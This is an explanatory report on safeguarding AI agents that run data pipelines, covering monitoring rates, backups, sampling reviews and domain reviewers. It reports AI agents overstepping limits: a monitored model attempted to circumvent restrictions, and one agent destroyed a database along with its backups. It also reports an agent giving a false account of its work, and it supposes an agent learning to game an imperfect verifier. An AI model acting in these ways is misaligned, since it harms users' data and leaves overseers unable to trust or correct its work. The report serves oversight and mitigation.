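Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, all aimed at completing the user's task. The chance of an attempt grows with the length of the job, and at 0.01% a job with 300 responses would have about a 3% chance of containing one. The 0.01% figure leaves out any attempts the monitoring missed.

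### Undoing mistakes and checking samples

Backups that the agent can't delete protect against mistakes that no checker catches. Grigorev's automatic backups disappeared with the database because they were part of the system the agent was managing. Lemkin's backups survived, but his agent's false report could have persuaded him not to use them.

Backups also expire. If the shop chain keeps them for 30 days and finance finds the missing corrections at the end of the quarter, the last good copy may be gone. The chain should therefore keep backups for at least as long as the interval between its least frequent routine checks.

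People can find silent failures by reviewing a sample of the agent's work, as physicians do in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot. Suppose 5% of an agent's nightly jobs fail silently and the engineer carefully reviews one job in ten. For every 200 jobs, the engineer will find one silent failure on average and miss about nine others. Sampling is good for estimating how often an agent fails silently, but too slow to protect particular records. The engineer would do better to review every change to finance's corrections and only a sample of the routine reloads.

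The reviewer also needs to know the subject. Somebody who checked only that the code ran might have accepted both of the agents' papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. The original researchers rejected them partly because the agents showed poor judgement about what is worth publishing and failed to back out of dead ends. For the pipeline, someone from finance should therefore look at the corrections, even if the engineer approves the code.

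### Whether specialists fail more visibly

Nobody seems to have tested whether domain-trained models fail more visibly than general ones. The comparisons in medicine, science and robotics mostly scored answers or completed tasks, and didn't count the failures each kind of model reported.

Some specialists may have an advantage. A date converter that can only return a date or a refusal can't overclaim in a report because it doesn't write one, but it can still turn 4 March into 3 April without warning. A domain-trained agent that plans its own work and writes its own summary would have the same opportunities to overclaim as a general-purpose one. If its developers trained it by reinforcement learning against an imperfect verifier, it might learn to satisfy the verifier instead of doing the job.

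In an experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents kept using a weaker astronomy model's answers when the general model would have scored much higher alone. This is weak evidence that specialists' mistakes can be hard to notice, since the experiment tested only one small specialist on one set of questions. There is far more published evidence of overclaiming by general models than by specialists, but this may only be because developers and outside researchers have examined general models more closely.
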